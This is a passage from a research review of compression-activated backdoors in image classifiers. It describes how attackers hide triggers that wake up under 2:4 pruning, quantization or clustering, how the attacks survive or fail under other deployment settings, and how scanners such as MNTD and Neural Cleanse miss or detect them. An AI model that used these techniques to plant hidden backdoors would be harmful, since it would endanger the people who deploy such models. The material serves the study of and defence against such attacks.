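The plain 2:4 rule can delete large weights that are in the same group. Suppose one group contains 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the next contains 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. The rule deletes 0.7 and 0.6 but keeps 0.04 and 0.03. If the tool first swaps 0.7 and 0.6 with 0.02 and 0.01, it can keep all four large weights. It also reorders the inputs to match, so the swap itself doesn't change what the layer calculates.

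Nvidia's software can search for the weight order that keeps the largest total magnitude after pruning. This is a problem for the attacker because reordering may put a weight meant for deletion in a group of even smaller weights, so that it survives, while pruning may remove part of the backdoor.

Guo and colleagues therefore made a second version of the attack with a stricter limit. The new limit compares each weight marked for deletion with its whole row instead of its group, and keeps its absolute value no larger than the row's median absolute value. The kept weights are then the half of the row with the largest absolute values. Any reordering must also keep exactly half of each row, so it can't keep a larger total than the trainer's choice does. Unless some weights are tied, any order that matches this total keeps the same weights.

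The stricter limit leaves less room to hide the backdoor. To compensate, the trainer forces the kept weights to be fairly large in the first phase, which raises the median and therefore the limit.

### Results for 2:4 sparsity

Guo and colleagues tested ten networks. One was a small network for MNIST digits, eight were convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and the last was a vision transformer, a newer kind of image model, for Tiny ImageNet. The MNIST trigger was a white patch and the Tiny ImageNet trigger a random patch, while the CIFAR-10 trigger was a picture of Hello Kitty blended into the photograph. They also ran Tian's attack for comparison. The average attack success rates over the ten networks were:

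| Attack | Released model | After 2:4 pruning | After 2:4 pruning with reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | 1.4% | 99.4% | 67.9% |
| Guo and colleagues, limit within each group | 3.7% | 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, limit within each row | 4.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

All three attacks worked almost perfectly against the plain rule. Reordering greatly weakened Tian's attack, whose success rate then ranged from 29.9% to 91.8% depending on the network. The version with a limit within each group did much better than we would expect from its weaker guarantee. Its success rate dropped noticeably only on the MNIST network, from 100% to 94.6%.

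A small change in which weights survive was enough to disrupt Tian's attack. In the attack's models, the plain rule kept 97% to 98% of the total absolute weight value that the tool could keep by reordering. An attacker could perhaps improve the result by including the reordering in joint training, but Guo and colleagues don't report trying this.

Tian's backdoors were slightly less well hidden than those from Ma's attack on quantization, which gave the attacker's label to at most about 1% of triggered images before compression. On CIFAR-10, the released models from Tian's attack gave that label to between 1.2% and 2.9% of triggered images. The figure rose to 9.2% for one network with the limit within each group, and to 9.5% on MNIST with the limit within each row. A tester who somehow had the right trigger might notice these rates.

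Pruning half the weights didn't reduce clean accuracy on average. When the limit applied within each group, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.4%. This is probably because the first phase trained the pruned network directly, while the second phase had to hide a backdoor using only half the weights.

The vision transformer's accuracy makes these experiments more realistic. It classified about 86% of Tiny ImageNet pictures correctly, far more than the networks in Hong's quantization experiments. The attack success rate was at most 0.1% before pruning and at least 99.7% afterwards. So a dormant backdoor is possible in a much more accurate model, at least for small pictures and this kind of pruning.

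The CIFAR-10 trigger is less realistic because blending a cartoon into a whole photograph requires access to the image after the camera has taken it, whereas a patch could be a sticker on a road sign.

Guo and colleagues ran their main tests with Nvidia's Apex library. They also tested PyTorch's version of 2:4 pruning, which applies only to fully connected layers, where every input connects to every output. Most convolutional networks have just one such layer, at the end. This left too little room to hide the backdoor, so they replaced it with three. With this change, the attack success rate after pruning was at least 99.7% for all ten networks, but a customer who had specified a standard network could notice the altered architecture.

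They also fine-tuned the pruned models on clean images amounting to 10% of the training data. The attack success rate stayed at 99.7% or higher, so the assumption that users won't fine-tune the model seems less important for this attack. But pruning had already activated the backdoor by then. Fine-tuning the released model before pruning is a different test, because it could change which weights are largest or upset the balance that keeps the backdoor hidden.

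2:4 sparsity depends on support in the chip, so these results apply most directly to models that run on recent Nvidia hardware. Many phones and microcontrollers can't benefit from 2:4 sparsity.

### Backdoors that someone inserts while pruning

*RIBAC* (Phan, Shi and colleagues, 2022) also combines backdoors with pruning, but its backdoor is never dormant. The original model contains no backdoor for a scan to find, and an honest engineer who pruned it would get a clean result. The attacker is whoever compresses the model, for example a company that offers compression as a service.

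The attack first chooses which weights to delete and designs a faint trigger that changes no colour value by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. It then adjusts the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, Phan and colleagues report an attack success rate of 100% at every level of compression they tried, from keeping half the weights to keeping one in 32. Accuracy on clean images was close to that of an ordinarily pruned model.

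Surprisingly, choosing which weights to delete gave very high attack success with only a small loss of clean accuracy, even before the attacker changed any of the remaining weights. The trigger probably explains some of this, since a carefully designed faint pattern can fool even an unmodified network. The result is still consistent with the earlier arithmetic of pruning. A trainer who plants a dormant backdoor has a harder task, because the rule in the deployer's pruning tool determines which weights are deleted.

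Phan and colleagues also pruned networks that already had an ordinary backdoor. On CIFAR-10, heavier pruning reduced the attack success rate and clean accuracy by almost the same amount. The attack success rate was 92.9% and clean accuracy was 93.2% with half the weights left, and they fell to 38.9% and 39.1% with one in 32 left.

### Weight clustering

There seems to be no published experiment in which weight clustering activates a backdoor in an image classifier, so the claim that it can rests on argument. Deployers can easily use clustering, however. *CompLeak*, by Li, Gao and colleagues, lists clustering, pruning and quantization as the three compression methods that Google's TensorFlow Lite supports. It is a privacy study of whether compressed models reveal which examples were in the training data, and it doesn't test backdoors.

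Clustering can change weights much more than 8-bit rounding can. If 16 groups divided the example layer's range of −1.28 to 1.28 evenly, each would be 0.16 wide and a weight could move by up to 0.08, sixteen times as far as with rounding. The trainer would also have many ways to hide a backdoor, because changing the weights in a group has no effect on the clustered model as long as their average stays the same and every weight remains in its group. For example, the weights 0.24, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.36 average 0.30, and so do 0.26, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.34.

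Each group therefore removes only one degree of freedom. In a layer of 10,000 weights with 16 groups, the trainer could make small adjustments in 9,984 independent directions without changing the clustered result. In principle, this would allow something like two-stage training, with the group averages replacing the scale factors and rounded weights.

The difficulty is predicting the groups. *A Unified Framework of DNN Weight Pruning and Weight Clustering/Quantization Using ADMM* (2018) explains that the software adjusts the centres as it runs. The usual algorithm, k-means, starts with provisional centres, assigns each weight to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. Different starting centres can lead to different groups.

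*Deep Compression* compares three ways to choose the starting centres and finds that spacing them evenly works best. Even spacing involves no chance, so a trainer could predict the result by running the same software. Another method picks the starting centres at random, so the trainer would need a backdoor that works for many possible groupings, much as Tian and colleagues needed one that worked for a range of pruning rates.

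Both clustering papers describe retraining the shared values afterwards to recover accuracy. This would move the values away from the averages the trainer had planned for, which might weaken the backdoor or leave it intact. Even without retraining, the failures of joint training with quantization suggest that the backdoor might not work.

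## What happens when the deployment or the attacker's access differs

In most of the experiments so far, the deployer compressed the model as the attacker had expected, and the attacker ran all of the training. A real deployer might calibrate with different pictures, target a different processor or choose a different pruning method, and a real attacker might control only part of the training. Some of the same research groups tested these cases, usually by changing only one condition of the experiment.

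### Calibrating with other pictures

The calibration set determines the ranges for a quantized model's activations but does not affect its weights. Suppose the signals in one layer never exceed 4 on the calibration images. The tool then spreads its 256 values between 0 and 4, and the quantized model cuts any stronger signal to 4. If the white square produces a signal of 10, quantization removes more than half of it.

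A deployer may have no suitable pictures, for example because the supplier keeps the training data private. Tian and colleagues therefore quantized the same released models three times, with 1,000 calibration images from a different source each time. The first set came from the training data. The second came from similar collections: CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 models, and Chinese traffic signs for the GTSRB models. The third consisted of photographs of house numbers. These are the mean attack success rates for the stealthier version of the attack, with medians in brackets:

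| Dataset and network | Training images | Similar images | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 89.7% (99.8%) | 89.6% (99.6%) | 78.7% (98.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 88.4% (98.9%) | 86.8% (96.3%) | 70.4% (77.2%) |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 99.7% (99.7%) | 99.6% (99.6%) | 95.4% (97.4%) |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 87.3% (97.9%) | 78.3% (96.5%) | 60.2% (54.5%) |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 99.9% (99.9%) | 99.9% (99.9%) | 99.1% (99.8%) |
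| GTSRB, MobileNet | 82.7% (99.7%) | 61.1% (80.6%) | 56.9% (53.2%) |

Similar images made little difference to a typical run, except for MobileNet on GTSRB. Images of house numbers weakened the backdoor much more, but only in some networks. The median stayed above 97% in three cases and fell to between 53% and 77% in the other three.

Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.1 points, so a deployer who tested accuracy wouldn't notice that the calibration images were unusual. The attacker can try several calibration sets on each finished model before choosing which model to release. A supplier could also include sample images with the model, and many deployers would probably use them.

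The plain version of the attack, which omits the extra training to imitate a clean model, was just as sensitive on CIFAR-10. With house numbers, its average success rates fell from above 98% to between 61.7% and 68.4%, so the extra training doesn't explain the sensitivity.

Tian and colleagues tried to make the attack independent of the calibration set. During training, they round only the weights and leave the activations at full precision, which also saves the time of searching for activation ranges at every step. The backdoor therefore doesn't rely on particular activation ranges, but it isn't trained to survive badly chosen ones either.

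Ma and colleagues got a different result with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which they calibrated in TensorFlow Lite using 100 images each time. The attack success rate was 99.99% with CIFAR-10 images, 99.70% with CIFAR-100 images and 100% with German traffic signs. But clean accuracy fell from 92.69% with CIFAR-10 images to 90.89% with traffic signs.

The two experiments used different toolkits and different unfamiliar images, and Ma's covered only one network, so they don't directly compare the attacks. The training methods may still explain much of the difference. Two-stage training keeps an ordinary backdoor in the quantized weights. Joint training has to satisfy conflicting goals from the start, which may leave the backdoor with a smaller margin, so that a small loss of signal disables it.

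### Other TensorFlow Lite settings

Ma and colleagues also took models prepared for the usual 8-bit conversion and converted them with two other settings. One stores activations as 16-bit integers, which keeps more detail. The other, called dynamic range quantization, sets activation ranges while the model runs instead of fixing them in advance.

The backdoor activated in all six combinations of setting and network on CIFAR-10, with success rates between 99.38% and 99.81%. This is expected because both settings round the weights to 8 bits in the same way as the usual setting. A deployer who chooses 16-bit activations for better accuracy therefore gets no protection from this attack.

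TensorFlow Lite can also store the weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, a setting that Ma and colleagues didn't test. Near a weight of 0.534, the values this format can represent are about 0.0005 apart, compared with 0.01 in the earlier 8-bit example. The rounding error is about twenty times smaller, so a backdoor designed for 8-bit rounding would probably stay dormant. The model would be half its original size instead of a quarter.

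### One scale factor per layer or per filter

Quantization software can use one scale factor for all the weights in a layer or a separate one for each filter. Separate scale factors fit the weights more closely and move the edges of the rounding cells.

Suppose one filter in the example layer, where the scale factor is 0.01, has weights that run only from −0.32 to 0.32. If that filter gets its own scale factor, its quantized values are 0.0025 apart. A weight of 0.106 rounds up to 0.11 with the layer's scale factor but down to 0.105 with the filter's own. The error is a quarter of the size and in the opposite direction, so an attack that relied on the original error would fail.

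Hong and colleagues tested this mismatch with their attack that ruins a network's accuracy. The figures below show clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8 bits, so a low number means that the attack worked:

| Network | Untouched network | Attack trained per layer, deployer quantizes per filter | Attack trained per filter, deployer quantizes per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 83.2% | 80.9% | 10.0% |
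| VGG-16 | 84.6% | 82.5% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.6% | 93.2% | 10.2% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The paper concludes that an attack trained per filter works whether the deployer quantizes per filter or per layer, while one trained per layer doesn't work against per-filter quantization. MobileNetV2 is an exception. But at 4 bits, the attacks trained per layer also worked against per-filter quantization, lowering accuracy to between 10% and 30%, while untouched networks scored at least 71%.

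An attack trained for per-filter quantization has to work with smaller rounding errors, which may make the network sensitive enough for the larger per-layer errors to damage it too. This explanation is more convincing for ruined accuracy than for a backdoor, because almost any large disturbance ruins accuracy, while a backdoor needs errors that favour one label only when the square is present. The test therefore doesn't establish that a backdoor trained for per-filter quantization would work with per-layer quantization.

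An attacker has good reason to train for separate scale factors, since Hong and colleagues say that PyTorch and TensorFlow use them by default.

### Phone and desktop processors

PyTorch quantizes models through a back end, the part of the software that prepares and runs them on a particular kind of processor. In 2021, PyTorch had one back end for the ARM processors in most phones and another for the x86 processors in most desktop computers.

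Tian and colleagues took the models they had trained for the ARM back end and quantized them for x86. None of the backdoors activated. They don't give a reason, but PyTorch's default settings used one scale factor per layer on ARM and one per filter on x86. The failure is therefore similar to that of the per-layer attacks in the table above.

Ma and colleagues report the opposite for a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. The released model gave the attacker's label to 0.7% of triggered images. After quantization, it did so for 99.51% with the x86 back end and 99.52% with the ARM back end. They note that the two back ends quantize weights differently, but they don't explain how one model worked on both or say which back end they trained it for. One network is little evidence that two-stage training generally works on both back ends, but it shows that a deployer can't rely on switching back ends as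 a defence.

Tian and colleagues argue that having to predict the back end isn't a serious limitation for the attacker, because there are so few back ends. This is reasonable if the attacker knows that the model will go into a phone app, but less so for a model in a public repository, where the same download may end up on several kinds of hardware. An attacker could try to cover every back end by adding a penalty for each one during training, much as Hong's loss covers several bit-widths, but the extra goals might make training less reliable.

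### Quantizers that deal with extreme values

A single unusually large weight can widen the range for a whole layer and make the rounding coarser for all the other weights. Hong and colleagues tested their backdoor against three quantizers designed to reduce this problem, in a setting where the attacker didn't know which one the deployer would use. OCS deals with extreme weights, ACIQ limits extreme activations, and OMSE chooses scale factors that minimise the squared error in both weights and activations.

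At 8 bits on CIFAR-10, the appendix to their paper gives these attack success rates for OCS and ACIQ:

| Network | Expected quantizer | OCS | ACIQ | Ordinary backdoor with ACIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 95.9% | 90.9% | 10.2% | 99.2% |
| VGG-16 | 30.8% | 29.8% | 32.5% | 95.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.2% | 99.3% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| MobileNetV2 | 96.6% | no result | 5.5% | 92.5% |

OCS hardly affected the backdoor. The attack doesn't depend on extreme weights, and Hong and colleagues found that the weights of a backdoored ResNet-18 had almost the same distribution as those of a clean one. With ACIQ, the backdoor stayed dormant in the three networks where the expected quantizer had activated it. At 4 bits, however, the backdoor activated in ResNet-18 and VGG-16 even with ACIQ, with a success rate of about 96%.

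Ordinary backdoors survived ACIQ at 8 bits, so the last column shows that limiting the activations disables something more fragile in the jointly trained backdoors, rather than simply erasing the effect of the white square. This fits the suggested explanation for why Tian's attack was sensitive to the calibration set and Ma's wasn't.

The paper reports the ResNet-18 backdoor's success rate with ACIQ at 8 bits as 99.4% in the main text but 12.0% in the appendix. The lower figure fits better with the paper's conclusion that limiting activations makes the backdoor ineffective, and with the results for AlexNet and MobileNetV2.

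The results for OMSE conflict too. For ResNet-18, the main text gives a success rate of about 25%, rising to 88% when Hong and colleagues switched off the limit on activations, but the appendix gives 97.7%. Several of the OMSE figures in the appendix look like clean accuracies entered by mistake. For VGG-16, the appendix gives success rates of 83.7% for the ordinary backdoor and 85.6% for the dormant one, nearly the same as the two models' clean accuracies at 8 bits (83.7% and 85.7%). The figures in the main text are probably more reliable, and they again suggest that the treatment of activations matters.

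A fourth quantizer uses second derivatives to keep networks accurate at low precision. It didn't protect a ResNet-18 from the attack that ruins accuracy, and the network was only 9% accurate at 4 bits. Hong and colleagues don't report testing it against the backdoor attack.

### An unexpected pruning method

In Tian and colleagues' experiments, pruning attacks were less affected by the attacker's wrong guesses. The attacker assumed the pruning tool would rank filters by its usual measure, the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the weights' absolute values). The tool could also rank them by the ℓ2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), which gives more influence to a few large weights.

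The ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms can rank filters differently. Filter A, with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, has an ℓ1 norm of 0.9 and an ℓ2 norm of about 0.52. Filter B, with weights of 0.8, 0 and 0, has a norm of 0.8 by both measures. The ℓ1 rule would therefore delete B first, while the ℓ2 rule would delete A first. Real filters have many more weights, and one with small weights overall usually ranks low by either measure.

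Tian and colleagues pruned their existing models with the ℓ2 rule and found little change. Most combinations still had attack success rates above 90% across the pruning rates they considered likely.

They then tried FPGM, which treats each filter as a point in space and finds the layer's geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the filters. The filters closest to it are the easiest for the others to replace, so FPGM deletes those first, even if their weights are large. An attacker who had hidden a backdoor behind small filters could no longer count on the deployer deleting those filters.

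FPGM also damaged clean accuracy more quickly. The models became too inaccurate to use before they reached the pruning rates the attacker had planned for, so Tian and colleagues tested lower rates that a deployer might accept. The attack was weaker at these rates but often still worked. It succeeded most often with the stealthier models trained for a range of pruning rates. Their success rates exceeded 70% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and for all three networks on GTSRB, and two of these exceeded 95%. Among the plain models, VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on GTSRB could exceed 50%.

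Attacks triggered by pruning may tolerate deployment differences better than those triggered by quantization, because the attacker has to predict only which filters will be removed, and different pruning methods can remove many of the same ones. With quantization, a small change in the scale factor can reverse the rounding error in a large share of the weights. But reordering the weights before 2:4 pruning greatly weakened Tian's attack in the tests by Guo and colleagues.

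Tian and colleagues suggest that deployers could exploit such mismatches by using rare compression methods and changing them often. They acknowledge that this offers little assurance, because the attacker may guess correctly or the backdoor may survive the change. Rare methods may also compress less well than standard ones, and developing new ones is expensive.

### Retraining only the last layer

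Some users adapt a downloaded model to a new task before they compress it. Hong and colleagues tested this with backdoored ResNet-18 networks trained on Tiny ImageNet. They adapted the networks to CIFAR-10 by retraining only the last layer on 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data, so all the earlier layers kept the attacker's weights.

After this retraining, the adapted model labeled 70% of test images with the white square "bird", although the attacker had trained the original model to label such images "cat". Retraining had replaced the layer that connected the trigger to "cat", but the earlier layers apparently still produced a distinctive signal for the square, and the new last layer happened to associate that signal with birds.

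The attacker can therefore still cause mistakes but can no longer choose which wrong label the model outputs. This would be enough to make a camera misread a stop sign, but not to log in as a particular person. The latent backdoors of Yao and colleagues avoid this problem because the attacker designs them for a label that the victim will add later.

The 70% figure is hard to interpret because Hong and colleagues don't give the rate for the same adapted model at full precision. The backdoor in their original ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet wasn't fully dormant, so some of the bias towards "bird" may have been present before quantization.

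The attack that ruins accuracy gives clearer evidence that a dormant effect can survive partial retraining. The adapted model was about 74% accurate at full precision and only 20% to 24% accurate after quantization. A model adapted from a clean network was still 71% accurate at 4 bits. Retraining every layer removed the backdoor in the same study, however.

### A few dishonest participants

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without handing over their data. A central server sends the current model to some of them, each trains it on their own data, and the server combines the changes they send back. A privacy technique called secure aggregation can prevent the server from inspecting any one participant's changes, which makes a dishonest participant harder to spot.

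Hong and colleagues simulated 100 participants training an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with 500 images each. Five of them worked for the attacker. The server chose ten participants at random each round, so on average one of the attacker's participants took part every two rounds. The five behaved honestly for about 2,000 rounds, until the model was reasonably accurate, and then began training with the backdoor loss on their own images.

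Over the next 350 rounds, the attack success rate rose from 20% to 81%. By then the server had received about 3,500 sets of changes, of which about 175 would have come from the attacker. The full-precision model stayed above 78% accurate, and the attack's success rate on it stayed below 20%.

So an attacker can plant a dormant backdoor without running the whole training process. But the five participants still had a lot of access. They received the current model whenever the server chose them, and they could make quantized copies of it and train with any loss function they liked. If the backdoor's success rate in the full-precision model was near the 20% limit, it was also less dormant there than in the best centrally trained models.

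The quantized model might not have been good enough to deploy. In a companion test of the attack that ruins accuracy, the shared model was only 44% accurate at 4 bits even before the attack began. The simulation also covers only the period when the dishonest participants were active, so it doesn't show how long the backdoor would last if they left and honest training continued.

### An attacker who supplies only pictures

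Many companies train their own models but get some of their training images from outside. A dishonest contributor can't use joint or two-stage training, because the company runs the training. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of language models, describes quantization-based attacks, including its own, as assuming control over both the data and the training procedure.

*Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (Huynh, Tran and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on image classifiers that requires access only to the training data. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's model, so they train a surrogate model that they can quantize and study.

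The attack also needs a specially designed trigger, which is a pattern that a second network, the trigger generator, produces to add to pictures. The attacker trains the generator and the surrogate in turns, so that each adapts to the latest version of the other, and then contributes pictures with the finished pattern to the victim's training data.

In this case, the attacker has to optimise the trigger instead of arranging the weights around a plain white square. The trigger must cause ordinary training to produce a model that is unaffected by it at full precision but responds to it after quantization.

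The attack therefore depends on how well the surrogate represents the victim's model. If the two networks learn to respond to the pattern differently, rounding errors may also affect those responses differently. The attacker also can't predict the random weights from which the victim's training starts, so the pattern has to work for many possible sets of rounding errors.

Huynh and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, CelebA's face photographs and ImageNet10, and against several defences. If the attack works reliably across different networks, it widens the threat considerably. A company that trains its own classifier doesn't have to worry about a dishonest model supplier, but it may still use pictures from strangers. It would also quantize the model itself, and it would have even less reason to suspect a model it had trained.

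### When the attacker does the quantizing

In QURA, the rounding attack in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, the attacker controls the quantization instead of the training. The attacker supplies no training data and plants the backdoor while quantizing a clean model.

QURA shows that someone who quantizes a model can insert a backdoor through rounding alone, but it isn't evidence that honest quantization is dangerous. As with RIBAC, the attacker is the person who compresses the model, perhaps someone who uploads a ready-made 8-bit version of a popular classifier.

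The owner of the original model can quantize it again with a trusted tool. If the attacker used QURA, the new copy won't have the backdoor. If the original model contains a dormant backdoor, the trusted tool will activate it, and both quantized copies will misclassify the same triggered images.

Comparing the two files weight by weight is less conclusive. QURA doesn't round every weight to the nearest value, but neither does an honest quantizer that uses adaptive rounding to improve accuracy. Li and colleagues also use this kind of rounding to defend against dormant backdoors.

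## Scanning tests before and after compression

A dormant backdoor doesn't work until the model is compressed, so before then a scanner can detect it only through some other trace of the unusual training. Tian et al. and Ma et al. both scanned their models before and after compression.

### Four scanners

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes a backdoor as a shortcut, because a small patch makes the model give any picture the attacker's label, while reaching any other label takes a much larger change. The scanner tries to reconstruct this trigger patch by searching, for each label, for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to pictures from all the other classes. If one label needs a far smaller patch than the rest, the scanner reports a backdoor targeting that label. It expresses the difference as an anomaly index and counts a value above 2 as a backdoor.

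The smallest patch that makes a classifier output the target label can't be larger than the trigger, because the trigger is itself such a patch. This holds only if the trigger works in the model being tested. A dormant backdoor's trigger doesn't work until the model is pruned or quantized, so before then the target label may need as large a patch as any other label.

Instead of searching for a trigger, the MNTD scanner feeds sample inputs to clean and backdoored reference models and trains a second classifier to tell the two groups apart by their output scores.

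STRIP checks pictures instead of models. It makes perhaps 20 copies of an incoming picture, heavily alters each one and runs them all through the model. Copies of an ordinary picture get a variety of labels. If the picture contains a working trigger, most copies still get the attacker's label. STRIP measures this variety as entropy and flags pictures whose entropy is unusually low.

ABS changes the value of one internal neuron at a time and measures the effect on the model's output. It treats neurons with an unusually strong effect as possible parts of a backdoor and builds triggers from them. If the best trigger changes the labels of more than 88% of pictures, ABS reports a backdoor.

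### AUC and detection rate

AUC measures how well a scanner ranks backdoored models above clean ones, and an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. To judge a single model, a tester has to choose a threshold score. Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also rejects more clean models. The detection rate at 10% false alarms is the share of backdoored models that score above the threshold when it is set so that at most 10% of clean models do.

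Tian and colleagues compared five models with dormant backdoors against ten clean ones in each setting. With so few models, a scanner that ranked them at random would get an AUC above 0.66 or below 0.34 about a third of the time. At their threshold for 10% false alarms, only one clean model can score above the threshold. Small differences between settings therefore mean little, and the overall pattern is better evidence than any single figure.

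### MNTD on the released models

For each combination of network and dataset, Tian and colleagues trained 4,096 reference models, half of them clean, and five classifiers to score new models. These are the average AUCs for ordinary and dormant backdoors, all at full precision. The pruning columns cover models made for a known pruning rate of 0.3. "Stealthier" again means the version that imitates a clean model.

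| Dataset and network | Ordinary backdoor | Pruning, plain | Pruning, stealthier | Quantization, plain | Quantization, stealthier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
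| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

MNTD detected ordinary backdoors well except in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where the scoring classifier didn't train properly despite several attempts with different settings. In the other five rows, MNTD's AUC was lower for every dormant backdoor than for the ordinary one.

Imitating a clean model made the pruning attack harder to detect on CIFAR-10. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the average detection rate fell from 66% for the plain version to 38% for the stealthier one. These averages also include the models made for a range of pruning rates.

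Quantization backdoors were harder to hide. On CIFAR-10, MNTD's average detection rate was 73% for ordinary backdoors, 56% for the plain dormant ones and 48% for the stealthier ones. For the stealthier MobileNet models, it was 68%. A repository that ran this scanner would have caught about half of the dormant models before anyone compressed them, while also rejecting one clean model in ten. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that these backdoors are relatively detectable and leave the problem to future work.

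The averages may overstate the scanner's chances, since an attacker could scan several models and release the one with the lowest score.

### Scores near zero on traffic signs

The plain attacks on GTSRB have AUCs far below 0.5, which means that MNTD usually scored the backdoored models as less suspicious than clean ones. A tester who knew that half the models were clean and half had these dormant backdoors could therefore tell them apart almost perfectly by reversing the scores.

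Tian and colleagues suspected that MNTD was reacting to the training for compression and not to the backdoor. To test this, they removed the triggered images from the plain attack's loss and trained new models, which had no backdoor but still learned to be accurate both before and after compression. They then measured how well MNTD distinguished these from ordinary clean models. For quantization, the AUCs compare as follows:

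| Dataset and network | Trained for quantization, no backdoor | Trained for quantization, dormant backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.34 | 0.31 |

On GTSRB the two columns nearly match, which supports the proposed explanation. The backdoor itself had little effect on the scores. Reversing the scores wouldn't help a tester in practice, because it would also flag honest suppliers who train their models for quantization.

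The CIFAR-10 rows vary more than Tian and colleagues' description of "around 0.5" suggests. For VGG-16, MNTD rated the harmless models about as suspicious as the backdoored ones, so its apparent success may have had nothing to do with the backdoor. For MobileNet, it rated only the backdoored models as suspicious, so it probably detected a trace of the attack.

A tester could expand the reference collection with clean models trained for compression and models with dormant backdoors. Neither paper reports testing this, so the results describe scanners whose users don't know about the attack.

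### Neural Cleanse on the released models

Neural Cleanse flagged six of ten clean MobileNet models for GTSRB at its usual threshold of 2. Tian and colleagues therefore ignored the threshold and compared each model's highest anomaly index. They also ran every search three times from different starting points and kept the smallest patch.

Neural Cleanse detected ordinary backdoors with an average AUC of 0.92 over the six combinations of network and dataset. On dormant backdoors, it generally did no better than guessing. Its AUC averaged 0.51 for the plain quantization attack and 0.43 for the stealthier one, and 0.52 and 0.51 for the corresponding attacks made for a pruning rate of 0.3. The main exception was ResNet-18 on GTSRB with the plain pruning attacks, where the AUC was 0.9 or higher.

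Even there, the scanner usually flagged the wrong label. When Tian and colleagues scored only the anomaly index of the attacker's target label, no dormant backdoor had an AUC above 0.4. This stricter test made almost no difference for ordinary backdoors. Neural Cleanse had probably detected an anomaly in some of the models without finding the backdoor. A cautious repository could still reject those models, but it couldn't tell the deployer which label the backdoor targeted.

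### Before hiding, after hiding and after quantization

Two-stage training produces an ordinary backdoored model along the way, so Ma and colleagues could scan the same network three times. They scanned it with its backdoor active, again after hiding the backdoor, and finally after quantization. These are the anomaly indexes from Neural Cleanse, with values above 2 counting as a detection:

| Dataset and network | Active backdoor, 32 bits | Released model, 32 bits | Quantized model, 8 bits |
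|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, VGG-16 | 4.6 | 1.66 | 2.72 |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 20.7 | 56.9 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 3.47 | 1.07 | 3.21 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3.94 | 1.16 | 3.11 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.08 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 3.23 | 1.13 | 1.01 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 3.21 | 1.73 | 3.25 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-50 | 1.24 | 1.42 | 1.09 |

Neural Cleanse detected six of the nine active backdoors, one of the nine hidden ones and four of the nine in quantized models. The paper's text lists a different four quantized models from those its scores clearly identify.

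Only one model with a hidden backdoor scored above the threshold, with an index of 56.9. This looks like a scanner malfunction, because the scanner flagged labels 8 and 4 when the attacker's label was 0. The score of 20.7 for the same network with an active backdoor is also doubtful, since the scanner flagged four labels and only one was correct.

All four detections after quantization are in networks where the scanner had also found the active backdoor. For CIFAR-10's VGG-16 and ResNet-18 and for GTSRB's ResNet-18, the index is above 3 when the backdoor is active, below 2 when the attacker hides it, and above 3 again after quantization. This pattern clearly shows a dormant backdoor. But the table has only one model per cell and no clean models for comparison, so it can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate, which would be useful given the six false alarms on clean MobileNets.

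The scanner gave the same pattern for a VGG-16 in PyTorch Mobile. The index was 1.24 before quantization, 2.57 after quantization for desktop processors and 3.32 after quantization for phones.

STRIP also distinguished the three stages. In Ma and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, triggered pictures had much lower entropy than ordinary ones while the backdoor was active, entropy as high as that of ordinary ones after they hid it, and low entropy again after quantization. They report the same tendency for the other networks and datasets. Neural Cleanse had missed the backdoor in this ResNet-50 at every stage, so one scanner may detect a backdoor that another misses.

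However, STRIP needs a picture that contains the trigger, so a tester who doesn't have one can't use it to clear a model in advance. It is better suited to a running product, where it might catch the attacker's first attempt. Checking each picture with 20 copies means running the model about 21 times instead of once, which is a heavy load for a device whose owner compressed the model to save computation.

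### Scanning the model that will run

Both groups conclude that someone should scan the compressed model itself. Tian and colleagues tested this on the stealthier CIFAR-10 models. The table gives the AUC before and after compression, with a pruning rate of 0.3:

| Network | Quantization, MNTD | Pruning, MNTD | Pruning, Neural Cleanse |
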